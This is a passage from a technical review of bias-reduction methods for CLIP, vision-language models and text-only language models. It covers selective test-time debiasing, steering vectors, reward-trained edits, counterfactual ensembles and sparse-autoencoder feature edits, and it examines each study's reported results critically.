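*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* automates the decision of whether to debias a text query. The method finds the photograph that best matches the query, then compares the photograph's similarity to the query with its average similarity to a list of attribute prompts. If the similarity to the query is less than 0.02 above that average, the method debiases the query. For example, if the best match for "a photo of a doctor" has a similarity of 0.25 to the query and an average of 0.24 to the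 attribute prompts, the difference is 0.01, so the method debiases the query. For "a photo of a bridge", the two numbers might be 0.30 and 0.15, so the method would not debias it.

The debiasing itself does not delete a direction. It briefly retrains the encoder of the query by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward, and resets it before the next query:

- Every query earns a reward for matching its best candidates, as judged by a larger CLIP model.
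- When debiasing is on, photographs from over-represented groups earn less. If 70% of the candidates look male, a male-looking photograph loses an amount proportional to 0.7 − 0.5, and a female-looking one gains the same amount.

To estimate which group a photograph belongs to, the method uses an attribute subspace computed from labelled faces.

An experiment on age skew in UTKFace, another collection of labelled faces, shows why the decision matters. Accuracy is for recognising objects in ImageNet:

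| Version | Age skew | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 0.421 | 68.3% |
| Matching reward only | 0.604 | 70.4% |
| Debiasing every query | 0.149 | 54.0% |
| Debiasing selected queries | 0.151 | 70.4% |

Debiasing every query lowered accuracy by 14 points, while debiasing only selected queries avoided this loss and gave nearly the same skew. Improving the match alone made the age skew worse. Most of the accuracy gain over unedited CLIP came from using a larger model to supply the reward. In the corresponding gender test, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.4% with the larger model, but only to 68.7% with a reward model of the same size. Gender skew was about 0.05 with either reward model.

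The selection has very low reported error rates, with debiasing switched on for 99.9% of queries from UTKFace, a face dataset, and 0.1% of ImageNet queries. But this comparison treats every UTKFace query as needing debiasing and every ImageNet query as not needing it, so it mostly tests whether the method can tell people from objects. It is weak evidence that the method can make the harder distinction between "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". The best match for the second query will probably also be close to the attribute prompts, in which case the method would balance the results by gender even though the user asked for women. The method can also miss queries that need debiasing. On FACET, debiasing sometimes stayed off because an object or background dominated the photograph.

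The method is also slow. On one graphics card, unedited CLIP took 4.5 milliseconds per query, while the method took 111 with debiasing off and 467 with it on. Projection, WRING and Lian and colleagues' formula need only a few vector operations once the directions are known.

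## Steering the activations of models that generate text

A generative model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on activations at dozens of layers. Researchers usually edit these activations with a steering vector, a direction added to or removed from the activations while the model runs. The model's weights stay the same, so an operator can turn the edit on or off for each request.

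### Finding a direction and removing it at every layer

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another:

1. Collect inputs that make the model talk about the attribute, such as photographs paired with the question "What is the race of the person in the image". Collect a second set of ordinary inputs.
2. Run the model on both sets and record its activations at one layer, usually near the middle.
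3. Subtract the ordinary average from the attribute average and rescale the result to length 1. This is the direction a.
4. While the model writes, replace the activation h at every layer with h' = h − (aᵀh)a.

Step 4 is the projection formula from the first section with a single column. The same direction can work at every layer because each transformer layer adds its output to a running total, so a direction tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next.

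LEACE uses the difference between the averages of two groups of people. Here the two sets of inputs differ instead in whether the model is about to talk about race. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the first for "race is the topic" and the second for the person's race. On questions about race, the average is (1, 1) for Black people and (1, −1) for white people. On ordinary inputs, the averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1). With equal numbers of Black and white people in each set, the sets average (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the difference is (1, 0). Removing that direction deletes the topic but keeps the person's race, so the model would mention race less often but could still use it in everything else it writes.

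### Fewer mentions of race in LLaVA

In *Debiasing Large Vision-Language Models by Ablating Protected Attribute Representations*, Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024) applied this procedure to LLaVA 1.5, an open model from 2023. They used about 1,000 images from SocialCounterfactuals, a collection of artificial pictures that show the same scene with people of different race, gender, age or build. They computed 32 candidate directions and kept the one that worked best on five held-out examples, a very small sample for making that choice.

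The direction also worked on real photographs. The researchers counted mentions of perceived race in three ways:

- A list of word pairs, checked by hand, gave a fall of 65%, plus or minus 10 points.
- GPT-4o, acting as a judge, gave a fall of 57%, plus or minus 7 points.
- A statistical method that corrects the automatic counts with human labels gave a fall of 62%, plus or minus 29 points.

The third estimate is the most trustworthy in principle, but it ranges from about a third to nine-tenths. The edit barely changed the descriptions' accuracy. GPT-4o classified 64.5% of them as matching the photograph without the edit and 64.3% with it.

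The direction captured more than race. When the researchers asked for five keywords about each person, the largest drops in probability were for "Black" and "Asian", followed by "coat", "professional" and "hair". All of these drops were smaller than 0.2 percentage points.

### PAR and PARzero

The first study covered perceived race and physical appearance. In *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time*, the same group (Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues, 2024) added gender, age and a second model, Llama 3.2 Vision. They call the original procedure PAR, for protected attribute removal. In the new study, it needed only 256 artificial images per attribute and 256 ordinary examples.

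Their second method, PARzero, needs no dataset. It computes a new direction for each image:

1. Run the model on the image and record the activations h(x, u) at layer 18. Here x is the prompt and u stands for the image tokens, the vectors by which the model represents the picture.
2. List the tokens that name the attribute. Define a loss L that measures how far the model's current scores are from a target in which these tokens score higher.
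3. Compute the gradient of L with respect to u, and shift every number in u by a small amount ε: u' = u + ε · sign(∇L).
4. Run the model again. The direction is a = h(x, u') − h(x, u), rescaled to length 1. Remove it at every layer while the model answers the user.

The main text and the supplement define the loss differently, and on one reading the step lowers the scores of the attribute words instead of raising them. This would hardly matter, because removing the direction −a is the same operation as removing a.

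Ratzlaff and colleagues collected 1.8 million responses to open-ended prompts such as "Describe this image in as much detail as possible". These are GPT-4o's counts of mentions per 1,000 responses. COCO here means real photographs with added labels for gender and skin tone:

| Attribute and images | LLaVA | LLaVA, PAR | LLaVA, PARzero | Llama | Llama, PAR | Llama, PARzero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
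| Race, artificial | 235 | 46 | 257 | 437 | 194 | 329 |
| Race, FACET | 21 | 1 | 23 | 136 | 24 | 77 |
| Race, COCO | 82 | 17 | 68 | 202 | 69 | 163 |
| Gender, artificial | 1,103 | 842 | 945 | 1,641 | 1,564 | 1,312 |
| Gender, FACET | 1,095 | 949 | 1,117 | 2,169 | 2,800 | 1,872 |
| Gender, COCO | 2,689 | 2,269 | 2,672 | 3,396 | 3,589 | 3,801 |
| Age, artificial | 771 | 365 | 783 | 869 | 893 | 792 |
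| Age, FACET | 242 | 102 | 257 | 246 | 125 | 162 |
| Body type, artificial | 329 | 158 | 301 | 259 | 121 | 198 |

PAR cut mentions of race by 56% to 95%, but its effect on mentions of gender ranged from a 24% decrease to a 29% increase. PARzero lowered eight of the nine counts on Llama but raised five of the nine on LLaVA. The researchers therefore overstate the results when they say that both methods reduce mentions in both models on all three datasets.

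The word-pair counts sometimes moved in the opposite direction from GPT-4o's counts. For gender on FACET, PAR reduced Llama's mentions from 329 to 120 by the word-pair count, but GPT-4o's count rose from 2,169 to 2,800. The two counts also differed before any editing. For race on FACET, the word-pair count for unedited Llama was 2,537, while GPT-4o's was 136. The word pairs may still include many phrases such as "white shirt", although the researchers checked the most frequent ones by hand.

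Whether PAR does better than prompting depends on the model. In all nine tests on LLaVA, PAR left fewer mentions of attributes such as gender and race, as counted by GPT-4o, than either of two prompting methods. On Llama, asking the model to rewrite its answer without bias cut mentions of gender on COCO from 3,396 to 1,180, while PAR slightly increased them. PAR did better for race on the same photographs, with 69 mentions against 125. The prompting results for Llama on FACET are identical to those for the artificial images, presumably because of a copying error, so they can't be compared with PAR's.

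### Fewer mentions are not equal treatment

All these counts measure how often a model mentions an attribute. Reducing mentions is useful in itself, since a user may not want a photo assistant to comment on a stranger's race or weight, but it doesn't necessarily make the model treat groups alike. For example, if a model mentions race for 300 of 1,000 Black people and 100 of 1,000 white people, an edit that lowers these numbers to 100 and 0 cuts mentions by 75% but leaves the model mentioning race only for Black people.

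A model can also convey the same information in other words. In one published example, LLaVA describes "a black man" without PARzero and "a man with dark skin" with it. In another, the edit for age removes "elderly" from a description of a woman, but the new text describes her as a native of India.

The researchers' sentiment test comes closer to measuring equal treatment. They used an automatic sentiment score to count negative responses per 1,000 for each perceived racial group, and then measured how much the groups differed:

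| Edit | LLaVA, range | LLaVA, variance | Llama, range | Llama, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 57.6 | 41 | 197.9 |
| PAR | 14 | 41.6 | 29 | 169.2 |
| PARzero | 11 | 16.4 | 49 | 309.9 |

On these artificial images, PARzero did not reduce LLaVA's mentions of race, but it narrowed the sentiment gap the most. On Llama, it reduced mentions by a quarter but widened the gap. The number of mentions is thus a poor measure of how evenly a model writes about people, though the sentiment figures have no error margins. The published figures for the prompting baselines can't all be right, because one baseline has a range of 152 and a variance of 188, which would require more than 60 racial groups.

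PAR also changed how often the models' output correctly mentioned a person's occupation. Removing the race direction from LLaVA reduced correct mentions by 30% on the artificial images. On Llama, correct mentions on FACET rose by as much as 42%. When asked directly for the occupation, the models gave answers as close to the correct label as before. PAR seems to change which facts a model includes unprompted more than which facts it can identify.

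### Editing some image tokens more than others

PAR applies the same rule to every token, including those that represent the sky behind a person. *GGSS* sets the strength of its rotation separately for each image token. It starts from photographs of faces that differ only in perceived race or gender and finds the main directions of the differences, four of them for five racial groups. It then measures how strongly each token leans along these directions, written b, and sets the strength to

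g = g₀ + (1 − g₀) · sigmoid(κ(b − m)/s)

Here m and s are the median and standard deviation of b across the photographs, g₀ is a minimum strength, and κ controls how sharply the strength rises. If g₀ is 0 and κ is 1, a token two standard deviations above the median gets 88% of the full strength, and a token two standard deviations below it gets 12%. A possible weakness is that many tokens may end up near the minimum or full strength, because m and s come from averages over whole images, which vary less than single tokens.

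The tests are a more direct measure of how a model treats people than a count of mentions. The model guesses a person's salary or education, picks which of two versions of the same person earns more, or decides whether someone is a nurse or a doctor. *GGSS* was compared with ten older methods adapted to this setting, including LEACE, and had the lowest average bias on all four models. The improvement was statistically significant on three of them, and scores on a test of general visual ability changed by at most 0.6 points.

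### DSO: training the edit for even choices

These methods all look for a direction associated with an attribute, on the assumption that editing it will make the model behave more fairly. None of them uses the model's decisions to choose the direction. *DSO*, an Apple study by Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), instead uses reinforcement learning to search for the edit that makes a model's choices most even.

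In the main test, the model sees a man and a woman side by side and answers a question such as "Who is the doctor?" If both are doctors, the question is ambiguous and the model should pick each half the time, so these pairs measure bias. If only one is a doctor, there is a right answer, so these pairs measure accuracy.

For each occupation, the researchers subtract the share of answers that go against the stereotype from the share that follow it. Per-occupation bias is the average absolute value of these differences. They also report the average with signs kept, called the stereotype gap, but warn against using it to measure bias. Suppose a model picks the man in 70% of pairs of doctors and 70% of pairs of nurses. The differences are +40 and −40 points, so the stereotype gap is zero even though per-occupation bias is 40 points.

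The edit changes the output h of the model's normalisation layers, which keep activations within a steady range:

ĥ = h + λ(a ⊙ h + b)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Training finds the vectors a and b, and the operator chooses the strength λ at run time, from 0 (off) to 1 (full).

During training, an answer gets a reward of −1 if it picks the gender the model currently favours for that occupation, and +1 otherwise. If the model picks the man in 70% of the doctor pairs, the average reward is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4, which is the negative of the bias for doctors. Maximising the reward therefore minimises per-occupation bias, as long as each occupation has the same number of examples and every answer picks one of the two people.

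Two restraints protect the model's other abilities. A penalty on the size of a and b keeps many of their entries at zero. The second restraint limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the steered model's answers drift from the original model's. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that a divergence of D changes an average test score by at most σ√(2D), where σ is at most 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1. A divergence of 0.02 could thus lower the average score by up to 10 percentage points. Training enforces the limit only on the training examples, so it may not hold for other kinds of questions.

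The training used 600 examples. These are the results for bias and for accuracy on the unambiguous pairs. For the moderate setting, the researchers chose λ so that the score on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, stayed within one standard error of the original:

| Model | Bias, no edit | Bias, moderate | Bias, full | Accuracy, no edit | Accuracy, moderate | Accuracy, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
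| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 32.7% | 22.9% | 15.9% | 95.7% | 95.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 25.8% | 15.4% | 8.7% | 96.5% | 95.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.9% | 23.5% | 10.7% | 92.4% | 90.5% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.5% | 19.3% | 15.0% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 30.2% | 24.6% | 23.4% | 94.8% | 94.2% | 88.0% |

DSO reduced bias on every model, but the loss of accuracy at full strength varied a lot. Gemma 3 12B lost none. The larger Qwen model picked the wrong person in a fifth of the cases that had a right answer, and its MMMU score fell from 46.0% to 37.7%.

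The older steering methods in the comparison mostly failed. Contrastive activation addition, for example, adds a fixed direction that leads away from stereotypical answers. On Gemma 3 12B, it lowered the stereotype gap from 18.3% to 8.2% but raised per-occupation bias from 26.5% to 30.9%. A fixed push will overshoot for some occupations and do too little for others, which could explain this result. An instruction not to discriminate barely changed the bias of four models and raised it on Llama from 30.2% to 39.2%.

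DSO also reduced bias in text-only language models that had to decide whom a pronoun refers to. For Qwen2.5 3B, bias fell from 60.4% to 5.9%, and accuracy on unambiguous sentences rose from 88.5% to 99.7%. But the model also answered "don't know" to more of these sentences, 45.6% instead of 13.6%, so the accuracy figure must leave those answers out. Counting all the unambiguous sentences, the model got about 76% right before the edit and 54% after it. The reward may have encouraged "don't know" answers. As the formula stands, they follow neither stereotype and earn +1, the same as an answer against the model's current tendency. The problem was smaller for Qwen2.5 7B, where "don't know" answers rose from 10.9% to 17.9% and bias fell from 53.5% to 6.6%.

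The study covers only two genders. It also leaves out fine-tuning, on the grounds that a fine-tuned model has no setting to adjust at run time.

### Combining the answers for several groups

A method from August 2026 removes nothing. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, shift the image's representation towards each of the other groups and blend the resulting predictions:

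1. Train linear classifiers to predict gender or race from the model's image representations, using 1,000 labelled photographs per group. The classifiers' weights supply the directions.
2. For a new image, estimate the person's group and move the representation along the direction that leads to another group. With four racial groups, this gives three altered versions.
3. For each token, run the original and the altered versions through the language model. Among its middle and late layers, find the one at which their predictions differ most.
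4. Combine the scores at that layer, with more weight on predictions that have low uncertainty, and choose the next token from the result. Only tokens with at least a tenth of the original's top probability are eligible.

For a photograph of a man, the model might give "doctor" a probability of 0.8 and "nurse" 0.2, then 0.4 and 0.6 once his representation has moved towards "woman". Averaging the scores with equal weights gives about 0.62 and 0.38. A photograph of a woman in the same clothes would start at 0.4 and 0.6 and move to 0.8 and 0.2, so the average would be the same. The model can still represent gender as long as its effects cancel out in the average, which depends on how well the shift imitates a real change of gender.

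The main test, GenderBias-VL, asks the model to choose between two occupations and measures how much its choice changes when only the gender in the picture changes. The researchers used the ten most biased occupation pairs, so the starting values are higher than usual. Each cell gives bias, followed by accuracy:

| Model | No edit | Projection | Prompt to explain biases first | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
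| LLaVA 1.5 | 23.2, 68.5% | 22.4, 68.7% | 13.6, 62.1% | 7.9, 68.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.7, 77.7% | 15.5, 76.7% | 7.4, 69.9% | 4.1, 76.0% |
| InternVL2 | 16.2, 76.1% | 16.0, 75.9% | 14.2, 75.7% | 9.1, 78.8% |

Projecting gender out of the image representations had almost no effect. This is evidence against editing the image representations alone, but it is not conclusive for PAR, which edits the layers of the language model.

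The ensemble also reduced racial bias on another test by 48% on average. In one case, LLaVA alone linked the word "terrorist" to Black faces 39% of the time and to white faces 12%. An even split among the four groups would be 25% each. With the ensemble, the shares were 29% and 25%.

In open-ended descriptions of men and women, the difference in positive sentiment fell from 1.7 to 0.5 points on LLaVA and from 2.4 to 0.9 on Qwen3-VL. On this task, projection also helped LLaVA, lowering the difference to 1.0. Scores on one general test fell by 0.9 points on average. Generating 128 tokens took 7.8 seconds instead of 5.5.

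Blending can overcorrect the bias. For a picture of a legal secretary, LLaVA gave the correct answer a probability of 94%, which fell to 77% when the gender in the picture was changed. With the ensemble, the probabilities were 76% and 82%, so the gap shrank but reversed, and the model became less sure of the right answer for the original picture. Xiao and colleagues tuned the size of the shift on a tenth of each benchmark, so results will probably be somewhat weaker on a new task that has no labelled test questions to tune on.

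### Steering vectors for text-only models

For language models, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison of steering with other methods in *Shifting Perspectives*. They steered Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, with vectors derived from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. A typical BBQ question describes a meeting between a 62-year-old and a 29-year-old and asks who forgot about it, and the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

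For each of eight topics, such as age or religion, the researchers took 300 questions and paired each with a more and a less stereotypical answer. They subtracted the activations for the two answers and used the first principal component of the differences as the steering vector. They added this vector to the activations at layer 13 or 14, whereas PAR would have deleted the direction. They chose the layer and the steering strength using a separate set of questions.

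They compared the vectors with an instruction to be fair, with a method called Self-Debias in which the model checks its own answers for bias, and with fine-tuning on the same BBQ questions. They also used two other bias tests. CLEAR-Bias counts non-stereotypical answers to prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and StereoSet combines a measure of stereotyping with one of language ability. MMLU tests general knowledge. These are averages over the topics in each test, and higher is better throughout:

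| Method | BBQ | CLEAR-Bias | StereoSet | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 68.5 | 70.6 | 50.7 |
| Instruction | 61.1 | 73.7 | 67.3 | 34.4 |
| Self-Debias | 55.4 | 70.1 | – | 41.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 58.4 | 70.7 | 79.4 | 27.3 |
| Steering vectors | 65.0 | 76.8 | 71.6 | 46.8 |

Of the four methods, steering did best on BBQ and CLEAR-Bias and lowered MMLU the least, by 3.9 points. The gain on CLEAR-Bias is good evidence that the vectors also work on other questions. Part of the gain on BBQ itself may come from steering the model towards "can't tell" in general, which is the right answer to half the questions.

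Fine-tuning did better than steering on all three StereoSet topics, on religion in BBQ (67.3 against 58.0) and on age in CLEAR-Bias (82.9 against 80.0). The steering vector for religion even worsened the StereoSet score, from 87.6 to 83.5. But the fine-tuned model scored 27.3% on MMLU, where random guessing gives 25%. It also did worse on BBQ than the model with a one-sentence instruction, even though it had trained on BBQ questions. Training had clearly gone wrong, so the comparison is weak evidence of what careful fine-tuning could achieve.

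Siddique and colleagues tuned a separate vector for each of eight kinds of bias and left combining them to future work. A company that wanted to reduce all eight at once would have to test whether the vectors interfere with one another.

### Hiring decisions with realistic prompts

Benchmark questions are short and artificial, and a model that does well on them may still be biased in use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed this for hiring. They gave language models real information technology résumés, changed only the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

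With short prompts, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 points in the four open models the researchers tested. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap grew to as much as 11 points in Mistral Small 24B, and to between 6 and 9 points in three leading commercial models of the time. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points. The gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, even after the researchers deleted everything about diversity from the company description.

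Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Reading the explanations did not reveal the bias. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision about a résumé when only the demographic details changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of the open models with a method called affine concept editing. It works as follows at each layer:

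1. Average the activations over texts about Black people and over texts about white people. The texts are artificial decision scenarios from an earlier study, and none of them are résumés.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rescale the result to length 1. This is the direction u.
3. Project both averages onto u and let b be the midpoint.
4. Replace every activation v with v' = v − (u · v − b)u, and do the same for gender.

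The affine edit moves every activation to the midpoint between the two group averages along u, whereas ordinary projection moves it to 0. If the averages are 10 and 12, the affine edit gives 11, while projection gives a value that may never have occurred in training. Ordinary projection left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, possibly because their activations are unusually large. The affine edit worked on all four models.

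The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most settings and less than 2.5 in all of them. It also worked when the résumés gave no names and mentioned only membership of a college's alumni network. Without the edit, the models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The directions came from texts that stated or implied race in other ways, so this result is good evidence that they capture something more general than names.

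The edit probably does not hide race from a linear probe. The theorem behind LEACE requires removing the whole difference between the group averages, but dividing by the standard deviations points u in a different direction. In the two-coordinate example from the section on CLIP, the averages differ by (2, 0.2) and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.05. This makes u (0.45, 0.89), and removing it leaves a difference of (1.52, −0.76), about 85% as long as the original. Karvonen and Marks explicitly aimed to make decisions fairer, not to erase every trace of race or gender. LEACE would also have needed a label for each token, and running text rarely has such labels.

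General knowledge declined only slightly in most cases. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

Overall interview rates changed more. With realistic prompts, Gemma 3 12B accepted 53.5% of candidates before the edit and 67.0% after it, while Mistral's rate fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain all of Gemma's increase. Raising everyone to the favoured group's rate increases the average by only half the gap between groups, so 12-point gaps in race and gender would each account for 6 points, or 12 of the 13.5 points Gemma gained. The edit must also have made the model generally more lenient, and an employer who used it would need to check the acceptance rate as well as the gap between groups.

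## Editing a few learned features

Steering vectors and projections depend on someone picking the right direction, and the one they pick may mix gender with occupation. A sparse autoencoder splits a representation into thousands of learned features, ideally including one for "female" and another for "nurse". An engineer could then turn down "female" and leave "nurse" alone. DeBiasLens and Sparse Embedding Modulation, both from 2026, apply this approach to vision-language models.

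### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the embeddings of a larger model, which stays fixed. It encodes an embedding x as a longer list of feature activations h, and decodes the list into an approximation x̂:

h = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_d h + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a weighted sum of feature directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the two matrices and the offsets b and c to minimise

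‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activations, weighted by λ, which favors descriptions that use few features. *TEVI* (2026), which edits CLIP's image embeddings, uses a similar two-part loss. DeBiasLens and Sparse Embedding Modulation use a variant called a Matryoshka autoencoder, which reconstructs the embedding several times with different numbers of features.

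Suppose CLIP had only two dimensions and placed "man" at (1, 0), "doctor" at (0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" at (−0.6, 0.8). Projecting out "man" moves both occupations to (0, 0.8), so the model can no longer tell them apart. A sparse autoencoder can have more features than dimensions, so it can give each of the three its own feature. It could also represent "doctor" as "nurse" plus 1.2 times "man", but the total activation would be 2.2 instead of 1. The training loss has no terms for gender or occupation, but its penalty on total activation discourages this combination. When each concept has its own feature, turning off "man" leaves both occupations intact.

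In this example, however, "doctor" still has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with "man", because the association is part of the direction of the "doctor" feature. Turning off "man" removes a stereotype only if the neutral query activates "man", which becomes less likely as the features better separate gender from occupation.

### DeBiasLens: switching off one feature per group

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, introduced DeBiasLens at the CVPR conference. It works as follows:

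1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the output of the image or text encoder, with eight times as many features as the output has dimensions. An and colleagues used about 87,000 FairFace photographs for images and the captions of about 12,000 photographs for text. This step needs no attribute labels.
2. Run labelled examples through it. For each group, find the features that are active in at least 90% of its examples but in less than 90% of every other group's. Keep the one with the highest average activation.
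3. Set the chosen features to zero and decode the rest into an edited reconstruction x̃.
4. Blend it with the original embedding: x' = αx̃ + (1 − α)x. The usual setting is α = 0.6.

Only step 1 of the method works without labels. The selection rule is also loose, since a feature active for 91% of women and 89% of men would count as specific to women.

An and colleagues measured gender skew in the top 1,000 FairFace results for four kinds of queries. These are the scores for CLIP ViT-B/16, where the figures for projection and SANER, which trains an extra layer to neutralise text embeddings, come from earlier papers:

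| Edit | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.219 | 0.335 | 0.198 | 0.325 |
| Projection | 0.154 | 0.374 | 0.150 | 0.520 |
| BendVLM | 0.108 | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.091 |
| SANER | 0.089 | 0.145 | 0.077 | – |
| DeBiasLens, images | 0.142 | 0.215 | 0.200 | 0.183 |
| DeBiasLens, text | 0.071 | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.081 |

The text version did best on adjectives and stereotypes, while BendVLM and SANER did better on occupations and activities. On the larger ViT-L/14, the image version worked better than the text version, cutting the skew for stereotypes from 0.300 to 0.112.

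### Fairer answers or more cautious ones?

An and colleagues edited the image encoders of two generative models, LLaVA 1.5 and InternVL2. They measured bias with a test from *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024). The model is given a photograph of a person and a question about whether the person has a particular trait or skill or would suit a particular job. It can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". A question counts as biased if the average probability of "yes" differs significantly between men and women.

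DeBiasLens cut the share of biased questions by 40–50% on InternVL2, and from 62% to 50% on LLaVA. For occupations, LLaVA's number of biased questions fell only from 14 to 13 out of 40. Using the reconstruction alone (α = 1) lowered that number to 9, but it also cut LLaVA's score on MME, a test of general visual ability, by 20%.

The share of biased questions can also fall because a model has stopped working properly. When the benchmark's designers deleted half the parameters of five language models, the average share of biased occupation questions fell from 56% to 31%, but the score on a general test also fell, from 60% to 5%. They also warn that training can reduce measured bias merely by making both "yes" and "no" less likely, and they interpret frequent "unsure" answers as avoidance.

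"Unsure" is a sensible answer to these questions, because a photograph of a face doesn't show whether someone can work under pressure. More caution is therefore an improvement, but we can't infer from it whether the model treats men and women equally when the picture does contain the answer. An and colleagues give a few examples in which the edited model moves towards "unknown", but they don't report an overall count of "unsure" answers.

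Their other test has the same limitation. It uses *SB-Bench* (Narnaware, Vayani and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of stereotype questions about pictures. In the version that An and colleagues used, the picture never shows the answer, so the correct response is always that the answer cannot be determined. A model that gave this response to every question would score 100%. DeBiasLens raised InternVL2's accuracy from 83.8% to 86.7% on gender and from 43.1% to 47.5% on age.

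InternVL2 did not become that cautious, since its score on MME, where questions have definite answers, fell by only 4%. But MME does not compare accuracy between men and women. The experiment lacks a control set of questions that the picture does settle, with half the correct answers contradicting the stereotype, like the unambiguous pairs in the study of DSO. This control could well matter, because *Fairness Failure Modes of Multimodal LLMs* reports that commercial models can fail on such questions when they have to reason against a bias.

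### Sparse Embedding Modulation

Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *SEM*, edit only CLIP's text embeddings and try to protect whatever the query is about. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on 8.5 million image captions, which took about an hour and a half on one graphics card. For each query, Sparse Embedding Modulation (SEM) then does the following:

1. Compare each feature's activation with its activations on 328 neutral sentences about scenes, animals, objects and activities. The relevance score r is the share of these sentences that activate the feature less than the query does.
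2. Give each feature a bias score s between 0 and 1. It is high if sentences about one group, such as "a portrait of a man", activate the feature more than both the neutral sentences and sentences about other groups do.
3. Compute M = (1 + r − s)².
4. Replace the activation h with Mh + (1 − M)m, where m is the feature's median activation on the neutral sentences, and decode.

For "a photo of a doctor", a medical feature might have r = 1 and s = 0, so M is 4 and the feature's activation quadruples if m is zero. A "male" feature with r = 0.6 and s = 1 has M = 0.36, so it loses about two-thirds of its activation. For "a photo of a female doctor", the "female" feature should stay unchanged because its r and s should both be close to 1. SEM therefore keeps some of the gender that a user asks for, although the boosted medical feature now outweighs the "female" feature.

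The same rule also preserves strong stereotypes. If "doctor" activates the "male" feature more than nearly all the neutral sentences do, r is close to 1 and the feature is kept. This may happen often, because a sparse feature is zero for most sentences, so even a weak activation ranks near the top. SEM probably reduces bias largely by boosting the other features.

Guimard and colleagues tested a version in which M depends only on the bias score. On ViT-B/16, gender skew for stereotype queries on CelebA fell further, from 0.495 to 0.334. But worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 43.3% to 8.1%, and the precision of searches for hair colour dropped from 72.9% to 64.1%.

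The next table compares SEM with the projection of Chuang and colleagues when both receive only descriptions of the groups. Lower is better for skew, measured over the top 500 results for stereotype queries, and higher is better for accuracy:

| Test | Model | None | Projection | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender skew, FairFace | ViT-B/16 | 0.346 | 0.521 | 0.277 |
| Gender skew, FairFace | ViT-L/14 | 0.326 | 0.164 | 0.298 |
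| Gender skew, CelebA | ViT-B/16 | 0.555 | 0.382 | 0.496 |
| Gender skew, CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 0.536 | 0.355 | 0.481 |
| Race skew, FairFace | ViT-B/16 | 0.795 | 0.818 | 0.749 |
| Race skew, FairFace | ViT-L/14 | 0.798 | 0.783 | 0.706 |
| Worst-group accuracy, CelebA | ViT-B/16 | 61.2% | 60.9% | 70.9% |
| Worst-group accuracy, CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 78.0% | 78.5% | 82.4% |
| Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 25.0% | 28.8% | 43.0% |
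| Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 39.6% | 47.7% | 63.1% |

SEM clearly did better than projection at classification. In search, SEM did better on race, but projection left less gender skew in three of the four tests. On UTKFace, SEM beat projection throughout, mostly because projection increased the skew. BendVLM, which needs labelled photographs, had much lower gender skew on FairFace than either method (0.105 and 0.080).

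### Do the features carry only the attribute?

An and colleagues checked their features by looking at the images that activate each one most. For the FairFace features, these images mostly share a gender, age group or race. But a "female" feature from an autoencoder trained on CelebA also responded to hairstyle, and 40% of the 25 age features leaned towards one gender. Looking at the top images is weak evidence that a feature represents only one attribute, since it leaves out the many images that activate the feature moderately.

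Guimard and colleagues measured how much gender and profession mix across the whole set of features, rather than in single features. They wrote sentences such as "A photo of a female carpenter" for 100 professions, with equal numbers for each gender. They trained a linear classifier to predict the profession, then a second to predict gender from the first one's scores alone. On ViT-B/16, the second classifier was right 92.3% of the time with raw embeddings and 80.0% with sparse features, where guessing gives 50%. The sparse features therefore reduce the mixing, but much of it remains. An untrained encoder with the same number of outputs would have been a useful control, because the number of inputs can itself affect which weights a classifier learns.

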